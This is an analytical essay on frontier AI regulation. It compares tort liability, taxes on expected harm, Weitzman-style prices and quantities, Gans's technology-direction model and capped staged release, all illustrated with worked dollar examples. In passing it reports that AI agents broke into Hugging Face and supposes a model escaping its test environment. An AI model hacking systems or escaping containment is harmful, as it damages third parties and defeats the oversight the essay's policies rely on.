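Another objection is that liability relies on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. Suppose the developer in the worked example wrongly believes that an untested release has a 1% chance of causing the accident instead of 5%. It expects to pay $100 million in damages, which is no more than the tests cost, so it skips them. The companies most eager to release would tend to be those that underestimate the danger most. Van der Merwe and colleagues would require every company to take precautions, whatever it believes about the risk. Weil would require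 developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer also has to judge the risk.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of the three, has since become more doubtful about relying on liability. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed regulation might be premature. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that regulation is now urgently needed before harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

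Ramakrishnan mainly worries that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. A study that finds a serious risk can later become evidence against the company that commissioned it. This happens in other industries too, but it matters more in AI because so many of the experts work at the companies that would be sued. Legislatures could increase damages for developers that fail to investigate or to hire independent auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and would legally require developers to investigate risks, with outsiders checking their work.

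He also warns that a developer facing ruinous damages may become more reckless. If it expects to go bankrupt anyway, it has little to lose from rushing to release a more powerful model that might earn enough to save it. The punitive damages Weil proposes could create this situation, since a $2 billion award for a warning accident might leave a developer close to insolvency just after its system has proved dangerous.

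Weil still sees a role for other instruments. He would subsidise safety research, because a developer that makes a discovery captures only part of its value. He accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight models, because releasing one can push rivals into a race, and no court would hold the original developer liable for that race. He would also consider security rules and government help against foreign state hackers, because a company may be unable to stop them however much it would owe in damages. The remaining disagreement is about whether liability or these other measures should be the main instrument.

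### Liability and innovation

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because AI can benefit third parties as well as harm them. A model that finds software flaws helps some criminals, but it may help more people defend their systems. The developer cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it may abandon a worthwhile model if it must pay for all the harm.

For example, if the developer that gains only $150 million from its system releases it after testing, society loses $50 million. But if outsiders also receive $80 million of benefits they do not pay for, society gains $30 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $50 million, so it keeps the system off the market. Under negligence, it runs the tests, releases the system and earns $50 million.

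Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. With a subsidy of $80 million, the developer in the example would earn $30 million under strict liability and release the system. He prefers this to letting developers avoid paying for harm, which rewards risky projects whether or not they benefit anyone. His solution is more precise than a negligence rule if the government can identify the valuable projects and pay for them. If it can't, negligence may harm innovation less, although it will also allow some harmful releases.

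Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim's case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

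Dean Ball, who proposed regulating companies instead of models, has broader objections. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) argues that American innovation has often depended on limits to liability. COVID vaccines and commercial rocket launches had legal protection, and software companies have mostly avoided lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts. He fears that broad liability would end the growth that software has brought.

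Ball also distrusts the courts. Judges and legal scholars created most of America's strict liability for products without a vote in any legislature, and the definitions meant to limit it gradually weakened. He expects the same to happen with AI, so that even a law aimed at catastrophes could eventually cover ordinary mistakes. Weil prefers legislation, which answers the complaint that judges would make the rules. But judges would still interpret the statute, and could gradually expand it.

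For most harms, Ball would let AI companies and their customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A hospital might accept more of the risk than a florist. Companies that took part would receive protection from tort claims. These contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the victims in Weil's phishing example never agreed to any terms with the developer. If the law took away their right to sue, they would have to rely on whatever compensation the two companies had promised them.

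Ball also suggests a safe harbour, which would protect any developer that follows industry best practice. Weil's criticism of Anthropic's proposal applies here too, since best practice may not be good enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a safe harbour reduces developers' incentive to do more than it requires, and could freeze safety practices at an early stage.

Ball doubts that liability alone does much to deter catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He would consider technical standards or collective insurance for catastrophic risks. Weil's insurance requirement partly addresses his concern, since a manager cannot ignore a premium due before release.

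### American proposals in 2026

The Trump administration also prefers liability to new rules, but it wants to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider this approach more effective. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, his new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

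The administration's position is very different from Weil's proposal, which starts from the view that existing law is too weak. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be or how a court should divide responsibility between the developer and the user. The administration's position is also hard to reconcile with a federal framework from earlier in 2026. According to The Fulcrum, the framework opposed open-ended liability and said developers should not be responsible when other people misuse their tools.

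In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 30, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would apply both kinds of liability to hacking by AI agents. Criminal penalties could deter the managers of a company that cannot pay damages.

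Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text would create a federal right to sue, with separate provisions for developers and deployers, and restrict contract terms that unfairly limit liability. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before offering a system in the United States. That would make them easier to sue, although victims might still have trouble collecting the money.

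According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, regardless of when the harm occurred. This could help people harmed before then, but it cannot change decisions developers have already made.

Calling AI a product would not necessarily bring the strict liability that Weil wants. Ball notes that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has recommended comparing a design's risks with its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft goes further by listing strict liability alongside negligence. The draft would also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*.

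A bill from another Republican, Cynthia Lummis, would reduce liability instead. According to PYMNTS, developers would receive immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish a model's main specifications. The professional could then judge whether the system was suitable, but outsiders harmed by an autonomous agent would have no chance to make that judgment.

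On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she describes it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. It therefore addresses external harm more directly than a law written mainly for customers. Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees liability as a complement to safety audits.

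### Europe's product law

The European Union has gone further by adopting a revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes some claims easier to prove, as Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes.

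Liability under the directive is narrower than the strict liability Weil proposes. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, although a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to property and destroyed data. Someone who lost money to an AI-run phishing scam would generally have no claim, and neither would a company whose systems an AI agent had hacked. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Weil most wants developers to pay for new and poorly understood failures, which this defence could excuse.

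In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue for negligence under national law, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over the withdrawal in a debate that October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called it a big mistake and asked for the directive back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new liability act that would also cover testing and development.

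Her proposal would fill a gap in the product directive, which applies only to products on the market. A model can do harm before it reaches the market if it escapes from a test environment. Ramakrishnan makes the same criticism of American product liability. He prefers negligence partly because it covers a developer's conduct at every stage.

The centre-right opposes another law. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, argued that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines. Fines go to public authorities, and someone harmed by a model would still have to find a basis for a claim in product law or national negligence law.

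## The case for taxing risk

The developer pays a tax on risk at release, so the tax works even if the victims never learn who harmed them or have each lost too little to sue. The developer also needs much less money to pay the tax than to pay damages. The developer with only $2 billion, which skipped the tests under strict liability, could pay a $500 million tax, so it would run the tests and pay $100 million instead.

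Like strict liability, the tax lets the developer choose how to reduce risk and charges for the risk that remains after testing. If the developer's engineers find a way to get the same result as the $100 million tests for $60 million, it can use the cheaper method and keep the $40 million, whereas a mandate would still require the standard tests. The tax authority must recognise that a new safeguard works before it lowers the charge, but the developer has a strong incentive to supply the evidence.

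A tax can also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen note that Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, with up to $10 million for the federal centre that evaluates AI models. In the example, a single tested release would raise $100 million. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of them. Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, since tax revenue otherwise goes into the general budget. An agency funded by a risk tax would also lose income as systems became safer.

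Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen point out that a tax bill can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation. The president can still veto it. Reconciliation also excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so the tax would qualify more easily than the safety standards an agency might need to calculate the tax. The government already has auditors to enforce a tax, and companies already have accountants to comply with it. This matters most to small firms that cannot afford a team for AI regulation.

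### How accurate the tax must be

The obvious objection to taxing risk is that nobody knows the expected harm. Faivre and Cen themselves call the probability and size of catastrophic harm from frontier models inherently speculative.

In the worked example, the tax can be well above or below the true expected harm and still lead the developer to run the tests before release. If the state charged half the true figure, the developer would owe $250 million for an untested release and $50 million for a tested one. It would earn $50 million without the tests and $150 million with them, so it would run them. The same is true of any tax that is more than a quarter of the true figure and less than twice it. Below a quarter, the tests cost more than they save in tax, and at twice the true figure the tested release makes no profit.

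The tax has to be more accurate for other developers. The developer with only $150 million to gain should stay out of the market. If the tax were set at 40% of the true expected harm, that developer would owe $40 million after testing, so it would release the system and earn $10 million while society lost $50 million.

Misjudging what the precautions achieve is worse. If officials wrongly believed that the tests cut the chance of an accident only to 4.5%, they would charge $450 million for a tested release. The developer would then abandon a system worth $100 million to society. A licensing agency could make the same mistake, since it needs the same estimate to decide whether to approve the release.

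### What to tax

Because expected harm is hard to measure, lawmakers may prefer to tax something that a meter or an invoice records. Two common suggestions are computing power and tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Economists call what a tax measures its base. Faivre and Cen say that the base of a tax meant to reduce harm should be observable, close to the harmful activity and something the firm can still reduce.

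Computing power and tokens are observable, but a tax on either is the same whether or not the developer has made its system safe. The table shows the result, in millions of dollars, for the developer with $300 million to gain.

| Tax | Owed if untested | Owed if tested | Profit if untested | Profit if tested | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +300 | +200 | Release untested |
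| On expected harm | 500 | 100 | −200 | +100 | Release tested |
| Flat, low | 100 | 100 | +200 | +100 | Release untested |
| Flat, high | 350 | 350 | −50 | −150 | No release |

Under a flat tax, the developer always gains $100 million by skipping the tests, much as Shavell's tanker company gains nothing by taking more care. The high tax stops the untested release, but it also stops the tested one, which is worthwhile. A tax on computing power could even discourage testing, because tests also use computing power.

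A flat tax makes more sense where harm grows with use, because people use less AI when it is more expensive. Even then it is crude, since a token tax is the same for a phishing email as for an explanation of a maths problem of the same length.

Each tax base also has a drawback. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on the tokens customers buy does not cover the training of new models, so it would miss harm from a system that escaped before anyone had bought access. A tax on purchases of computing power covers both training and use, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, unless the tax also covered the computing power they use internally. A tax on data centres' electricity would also fall on computing unrelated to AI. The operators would pass the cost on, and developers might move their computing to a state or country without the tax.

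Tokens may also be hard to define. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that officials could identify one when digital things can be endlessly divided and rearranged.

A tax on profits is no better at encouraging precautions. If the state took half of the developer's profit, the developer would still keep $150 million from an untested release and $100 million from a tested one. Faivre and Cen consider taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models, because the firms that build them gain the most. They concede that this tax would not put a price on any particular harm.

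They also suggest lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests). Suppose the state charges $200 million for any release but gives back $150 million if the system passes. The developer earns $100 million if it skips the tests and $150 million if it does the safety work properly, so it does the work. But if it could train the system to pass for $20 million without making it any safer, it would earn $230 million. Faivre and Cen warn about this kind of gaming. The tax authority would have to change the benchmarks regularly and check that they still measured danger, which is much the same job as a safety regulator's.

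### Taxes on danger, gains and lost wages

American politicians proposed many taxes on AI in 2026, mostly for reasons other than safety. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers began debating which tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve. The aim matters because a tax meant to share the gains from AI should be based on profits, while one meant to reduce danger should be based on risk.

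One aim of taxing AI is to make up for revenue the government would lose if AI replaced many workers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, such as payroll and income taxes. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, treats AI taxes as a possible substitute. It distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as capital to produce other things.

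The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August, is about jobs. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for a new agency to create jobs, and the tax would help offset the tax break companies get when they automate work (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*). A developer with $300 million of AI revenue would owe $9 million at the 3% rate, whether or not it had tested its system. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the three sponsors, deals with dangerous models separately in the SAFE AI Act.

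Other proposals would give the public a share of the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that generative AI firms would pay in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has a similar bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. According to Osmonbekov, it is a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part ownership of them. The bill's text describes a tax on "systemically important AI activity", but the companies could not lower the tax by making their models safer.

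Taxes on data centres address one external harm, the strain on local electricity and water supplies. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden proposed ending tax breaks for new data centres and adding an excise tax to help affected communities and workers. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* also describes a House bill for a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour. These taxes might lead developers to save electricity, but a dangerous model and a safe one can use the same amount.

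No government appears to have enacted a tax on the safety risk of AI, and none of these bills proposes one. Ramzanali's 34 taxes include charges on robotaxis, layoffs and surveillance advertising, but none would rise or fall with the danger of a model. The tax on expected harm therefore exists only in economic theory so far, whereas disclosure laws are in force and courts already award damages for negligence.

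### Harms that should not have a price

Faivre and Cen think taxes are poorly suited to some harms, even if the state can measure them. Their main examples are loss of privacy and discrimination. A tax on discriminatory hiring software would imply that employers may discriminate as long as they pay. People have a right not to be treated that way, however much the employer pays, so a ban is more suitable.

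Faivre and Cen also worry about irreversible harm, including from unsafe AI development. One concern is that a company may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. The worked example suggests this concern is exaggerated, because even a very profitable developer saves money by testing. If it stood to gain $1 billion, it would earn $500 million after tax from an untested release and $800 million from a tested one. But it would still release a system with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. If people would refuse that risk whatever the benefits, the state should forbid the release. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing irreversible harm close to its source, at the developer, since a tax on users would come too late for a model released without safeguards.

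### Prices and quantities

A tax sets a price and lets the developer decide how much safety to supply, whereas a rule sets the amount of safety and lets the cost vary. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows which is better when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost.

Let q be the amount of something useful, such as clean air or, for AI, rounds of safety testing. The benefit to society is B(q) and the cost to the firm is C(q). If the regulator knew both, it could order the best amount or set the price that led the firm to choose it, and the result would be identical. Under uncertainty, Weitzman's approximation for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

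Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here Δ is the expected gain to society from using a price instead of a quantity. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost, the cost of one more round, has an average squared error of σ². Marginal cost rises at rate C″ with each round. Marginal benefit changes at rate B″, which is negative because each round is worth less than the one before. Since σ² and C″ are positive, Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″. The price is therefore better than the quantity when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and worse when it rises more slowly.

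Suppose each round of testing costs $1 million more than the last (C″ = 1) and brings $3 million less benefit (B″ = −3). The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is $4 million too high or too low, with equal probability (σ² = 16). Then Δ = −24 + 8 = −16, so a tax does $16 million worse on average than a rule. If each round turns out to cost $4 million more than expected, a developer that pays a fixed tax for each round it skips will skip four more rounds than the regulator planned. It would be best to skip only one more, so a rule that held the developer to the planned number would come closer. But if marginal benefit fell by only $0.5 million a round, Δ would be +4 and the tax would be better.

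Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest operators, but too few might come, which would be a disaster. Ordering the flights directly would be less efficient but much safer.

AI would resemble the rescue if harm rose steeply once safety fell below some level, for example if a slightly weaker safeguard let a model give complete instructions for a biological weapon. A small error in setting the tax could then be catastrophic, so a fixed minimum level of safety would be better. A tax is better where harm rises evenly as safety falls, as it might with spam or minor fraud.

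Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it makes taxes and rules equally inaccurate, unless it is linked to uncertainty about costs. If the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to make safe, a tax lets developers cut back on safety when it is most valuable, which favours a rule.

Weitzman shows that taxes are more attractive when there are many firms whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads the firms with low costs to do more of the risk reduction. This advantage disappears if all the firms' costs move together. The United States has only about five frontier labs, and they use similar methods, so the advantage is small for them. It might be larger among the thousands of companies that deploy AI in different industries.

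Weitzman compares a single price with a single quantity, but acknowledges that a regulator could in principle announce a whole schedule of prices. The tax on expected harm is such a schedule, since it charges $500 million at a 5% risk and $100 million at 1%. Because the charge would rise as steeply as the harm, developers would have good reason to avoid the dangerous range. Steeply rising harm is therefore an argument against a flat rate per token or per unit of computing power, but a much weaker one against an accurate risk tax. But the state would have to know where the harm begins to climb to set the schedule, and it has very little evidence of this for catastrophic risks.

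*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the comparison to several governments whose pollution affects each other. If their uncertainties are independent, each government does best by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits alone. A country that ignored the harm its AI companies did abroad could therefore choose a tax when a limit would be better for the world.

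### Choosing between technologies

Developers also decide what kind of AI to build, and some economists want governments to steer them towards systems that people can control more easily. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this as a choice between two competing technologies. Either may prove harmful, and people find out mainly by using it. Researchers choose which technology to improve, and each industry then adopts the one that is worth more to it. Without any law, neither group takes the harm into account, and researchers concentrate on whichever technology is ahead.

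Suppose that, in an industry ideally suited to a technology, each successful round of research adds 10 to the technology's value, and a harmful technology does harm of 15. Both figures are smaller in other industries. After one advance, a harmful technology is worth 10, which is less than the harm it does, so it becomes worth using only after a second advance raises its value to 20.

Suppose A has advanced once and is known to be harmful, while B has not advanced and has a 40% chance of being harmful. Another advance in A would be worth 5 after subtracting the harm. A first advance in B would be worth 10 minus an expected harm of 6, or 4. Society should therefore put more researchers on A, even though it knows A is harmful. With these figures, that holds whenever B's chance of being harmful is above one-third.

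A tax can achieve this if the state may charge for expected harm as well as proven harm. A's providers would pay 15 and B's would pay 6, even though nobody had used B yet. Gans proves that such a tax leads industries and researchers to make the best choices. The proof relies on an assumption about the returns to research that removes a separate tendency to crowd into the leading technology.

Gans doubts that governments could tax a harm nobody has observed, so also considers a tax on known harm only. Under that tax, A's users pay 15 and B's users pay nothing. The table shows the results if both technologies advanced, making A worth 20 and B worth 10, and industries were spread evenly between those that suit A and those that suit B.

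| Policy | Charge for using A | Expected charge for using B | Industries that use A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Tax on expected harm (the best outcome) | 15 | 6 | 56% |
| Tax on known harm only | 15 | 0 | 33% |
| Liability, up to the technology's value | 15 | 4 | 45% |

The restricted tax drives too many industries to B, only because nobody has yet shown that B is harmful. The tax also draws researchers away from improving A. Gans finds that the state could do better by taxing A at less than the harm it does, and in some cases should subsidise it. But the right rate depends on how the research turns out, so the state could not set it in advance.

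Liability does better because B's users know they will have to pay if B proves harmful. Liability still falls short of the best outcome here, because Gans assumes that nobody can pay more than the technology is worth. In every case in the model, liability is at least as good as the restricted tax, which is at least as good as a ban on using the harmful technology. A ban on researching that technology is worse still, since people can keep using the early version but nobody may improve it.

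This ranking is a reason to prefer liability to taxes only under some restrictions on the tax. An unrestricted tax achieves the best outcome, so liability cannot improve on it. Gans also assumes that courts will make everyone who profited from the technology pay, and calls even the possibility of imposing liability a relatively optimistic assumption.

The model covers only harm moderate enough for further progress to outweigh. If the harm were above 20 in the example, even the improved version of A would not be worth using, and the case for bans would be stronger. An AI system that could help someone start a pandemic would probably belong in that category.

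## The case for staged release, then approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer staged release, followed by approval for everyone or withdrawal, because they assume that the developer is more optimistic about the danger than the rest of society and that neither side can persuade the other. In Gans's model, by contrast, everyone starts with the same estimate of it.

Leading AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton think such fears are exaggerated. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes the risks seriously but has said that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Under staged release, people would still learn from use, but the state would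 decide how many users could take part.

### The two-period model

The model has one developer, N households and two periods, the short run and the long run. Each household that uses the system gains u, and the developer sets the price to capture the whole gain. Each additional user does some harm to every household. At the start, nobody knows how large the harm is.

In the first period, the developer sells the system to µ₁ users, which may reveal how harmful it is. The chance of this is (µ₁/κ)^α for a trial of up to κ users and 100% for any larger one. So κ is the smallest number of users that makes a trial certain to reveal how harmful the system is, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how informative smaller trials are. When α is close to zero, even a tiny trial is almost always enough. In the second period, the developer either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it.

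Some systems need no trial. Immediate release to everyone is best for society if

u − σᵢ² ≥ (N + χ)σₑ²

Here σᵢ² is the expected harm to a user from the system, and σₑ² is the expected harm that one more user does to each household. χ is 1 if the developer suffers as much from the external harm as a household does, and 0 if it does not suffer from it. In words, the benefit to one more user must be at least as large as the harm that user does to everyone else.

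In its own comparison, the developer replaces N + χ with χ and uses its own, lower estimate of the harm. If χ is 0, it sells to everyone at once, however dangerous the system is. If χ is 1 and there are a million households, the developer counts the harm once, while society counts it 1,000,001 times. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore run a voluntary trial only if it fears enormous harm.

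### How large the trial should be

Suppose a million households would each pay $1,000 to use a new system. The regulator thinks the system is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $102,000 of external harm per user, which is about ten cents to each household. The expected harm per user is $51,000. After subtracting the $1,000 that each user gains, releasing the system to everyone would cost society an expected $50 billion.

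A trial may still be worthwhile. Each tester costs society $50,000 on average ($51,000 of expected harm minus a $1,000 benefit). But if the system proves harmless, releasing it to everyone in the second period will bring $1 billion in benefits. If it proves harmful, the state can withdraw it. The trial's result is therefore worth $500 million to society, assuming that it shows conclusively whether the system is harmful and that both periods count equally.

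Guerreiro and colleagues summarise this in a benefit-cost ratio, Λ, which divides the value of an answer per household by the cost of one tester. Here it is $500 divided by $50,000, or 0.01. (If the second period counts for more than the first, the ratio rises in proportion.) The best size for the trial is

µ₁ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

or κ if the formula gives a larger number, since further testers would reveal nothing more. With κ = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the expression in the first brackets is 0.5 and the exponent is 2, so the best trial has 2,500 users. At that size, one more tester raises the chance of an answer by about 0.01 percentage points. When an answer is worth $500 million, this is worth $50,000, exactly what the tester costs.

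Now suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless. It values an answer at $800 million, because it expects good news. Even if it paid the full $50,000 cost of each tester, its ratio would be 0.016 and it would choose a trial of 6,400 users.

| Users in the trial | Chance of an answer | Expected gain, as the regulator sees it | Expected gain, as the developer sees it |
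|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30% | $105 million | $195 million |
| 2,500 | 50% | $125 million | $275 million |
| 6,400 | 80% | $80 million | $320 million |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | $300 million |

By the regulator's estimate, the 3,900 extra testers cost $195 million and add only $150 million to the value of the trial.

### Why damages fail when developers are optimistic

If the developer and society agreed about the danger, the state could charge the developer for any harm that occurred. Guerreiro and colleagues call this charge an ex post tax, and it works like strict liability that nobody escapes. The developer would then choose the best trial and release on its own.

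Disagreement changes this because a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay. The developer with $300 million to gain skipped the tests when it underestimated the risk of an untested release, and it also skips them if it underestimates both risks. Suppose it could afford to pay for the $10 billion accident, but believes the risk is 1% without the tests and 0.2% with them, when the true figures are 5% and 1%. Without the tests, it expects to pay $100 million in damages and be left with $200 million. With them, it expects to pay $20 million in damages and be left with $180 million. If the accident happens, the developer will pay in full, but only after the harm has been done.

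In the trial example, the optimistic developer expects to pay $20,400 in damages per tester (20% of $102,000). After subtracting the $1,000 price, it expects each tester to cost $19,400 instead of $50,000. It therefore tests the system on 10,000 people, four times the best number, and by the regulator's estimate society gains nothing from the trial. A developer that put the chance of harm below about 1% would expect to pay less than $1,000 in damages per user, so it would sell to everyone immediately.

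A court could offset the optimism by increasing the damages. The developer in the $300 million example underestimates both risks by a factor of five, so fivefold damages would lead it to run the tests. But the court would have to know what the developer believed when deciding whether to test.

### Why the right tax depends on hidden beliefs

A tax set in advance avoids part of this problem, because the state uses its own estimate of the risk. In the $300 million example, an accurate tax would make even the optimistic developer run the tests.

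The tax is less effective when the first release is also a way to learn. If the state charges $51,000 per tester, the developer pays for the full expected harm, but it still overvalues the answer and chooses a trial of 6,400 users. To correct this, the state must also charge for the difference in beliefs. The developer values an answer at $300 million more than society does, and a trial of 2,500 users has a 50% chance of giving one, so the extra charge is $150 million. With $127.5 million for the expected harm, the total tax on that trial would be $277.5 million.

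Only the developer knows that it believes the system has an 80% chance of being harmless. If it tells the regulator 50%, it avoids the extra $150 million, so it has good reason to pretend to be more worried than it is, and the regulator can't check.

The state could instead set one tax rate for all developers, but a single rate can be right only on average. In this example, with a tax of $81,000 per tester, the developer that puts the chance of safety at 80% would choose 2,500 users. A developer that puts the chance at 60% would choose about 1,400, and one that is certain of safety would choose about 3,900.

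A cap avoids the problem. If the regulator allows at most 2,500 users in the first period, all three developers will use the full allowance, because each wants to sell to more people. The regulator does not need to know how optimistic each one is. After the trial, it either lifts the cap or lowers it to zero. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best outcome, judged by society's estimate of the risk. It also works when the developer could not afford to pay damages.

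### How far the result holds

The policy is best only if the regulator's beliefs are right. Suppose the developer in the example is right that the system has an 80% chance of being harmless. A trial of 2,500 users is then worth about $350 million to society, but a trial of 10,000 would be worth about $610 million. The cap is also very sensitive to the regulator's estimate. A regulator that put the chance of safety at 40% would allow about 1,100 users, and one that put it at 60% would allow about 5,700. The regulator would also have to know κ and α, which describe how much a trial can reveal, before anyone has used the system.

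The cap's advantage over taxes depends on the kind of tax. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the cap with a tax that is the same for each user, and concede that a discontinuous tax could copy the cap. For example, the state could charge nothing for a trial of exactly 2,500 users and take all the developer's expected earnings for a trial of any other size. The regulator would need the same information to set this tax as to set the cap, and the tax would raise no money for oversight because nobody is supposed to pay it.

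The model has a single developer. In a real market, a company limited to 2,500 users might lose customers to a rival whose system the regulator considered safer, or to a foreign company outside the regulator's control. Rivals could also learn from the company's trial without sharing its cost. Competition may also make it harder for regulators to get reliable information from firms, as it does in a model by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues cite.

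In the 2026 paper, the developer has already built its system. In the 2024 version, it chooses how innovative to make the system, and more innovative systems have more uncertain effects. Testing followed by approval guarantees the best outcome in the 2026 paper but not in the 2024 version, because there the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation. As under the testing mandate, an approved developer doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it has too little reason to build something safer than the regulator requires.

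The regulator also has to act on the results. In the model, the regulator withdraws any system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, but a real government may hesitate to withdraw a popular product, or may withdraw a useful one after a minor scare. If the release can't be reversed, the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator must decide at the start whether to permit or forbid the system.

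Some other changes to the model matter less. If each trial had a fixed cost, some systems would not be worth testing. If people ignored harm to themselves, the developer could charge a higher price and would have even more reason to release the system, but a cap would still work. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite work by Koh and Sanguanmoo in favour of limits that change as evidence arrives. Such limits would suit a release in more than two steps.

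Guerreiro and colleagues think liability does better when developers know much more about the risk than regulators, when the two sides largely agree, and when courts can make developers pay. But a well-informed developer and an over-optimistic one can look the same to outsiders, since both say the regulator exaggerates the danger. A cap could therefore stop a useful release by a well-informed developer, while liability could permit a harmful one by an over-optimistic developer.

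They also suggest that Europe, with its bans and regulatory sandboxes, is closer to their policy, while the United States relies more on liability. Events in 2026 make this contrast less clear.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited scale under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea for financial technology, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI or take part in a shared one.

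The company and the national authority agree on a plan that covers the goals, timetable and safeguards. The authority can suspend or end the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act. It must still pay for any damage it causes to other people, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* states. This liability may discourage companies from joining, but it lets people harmed in a trial claim compensation.

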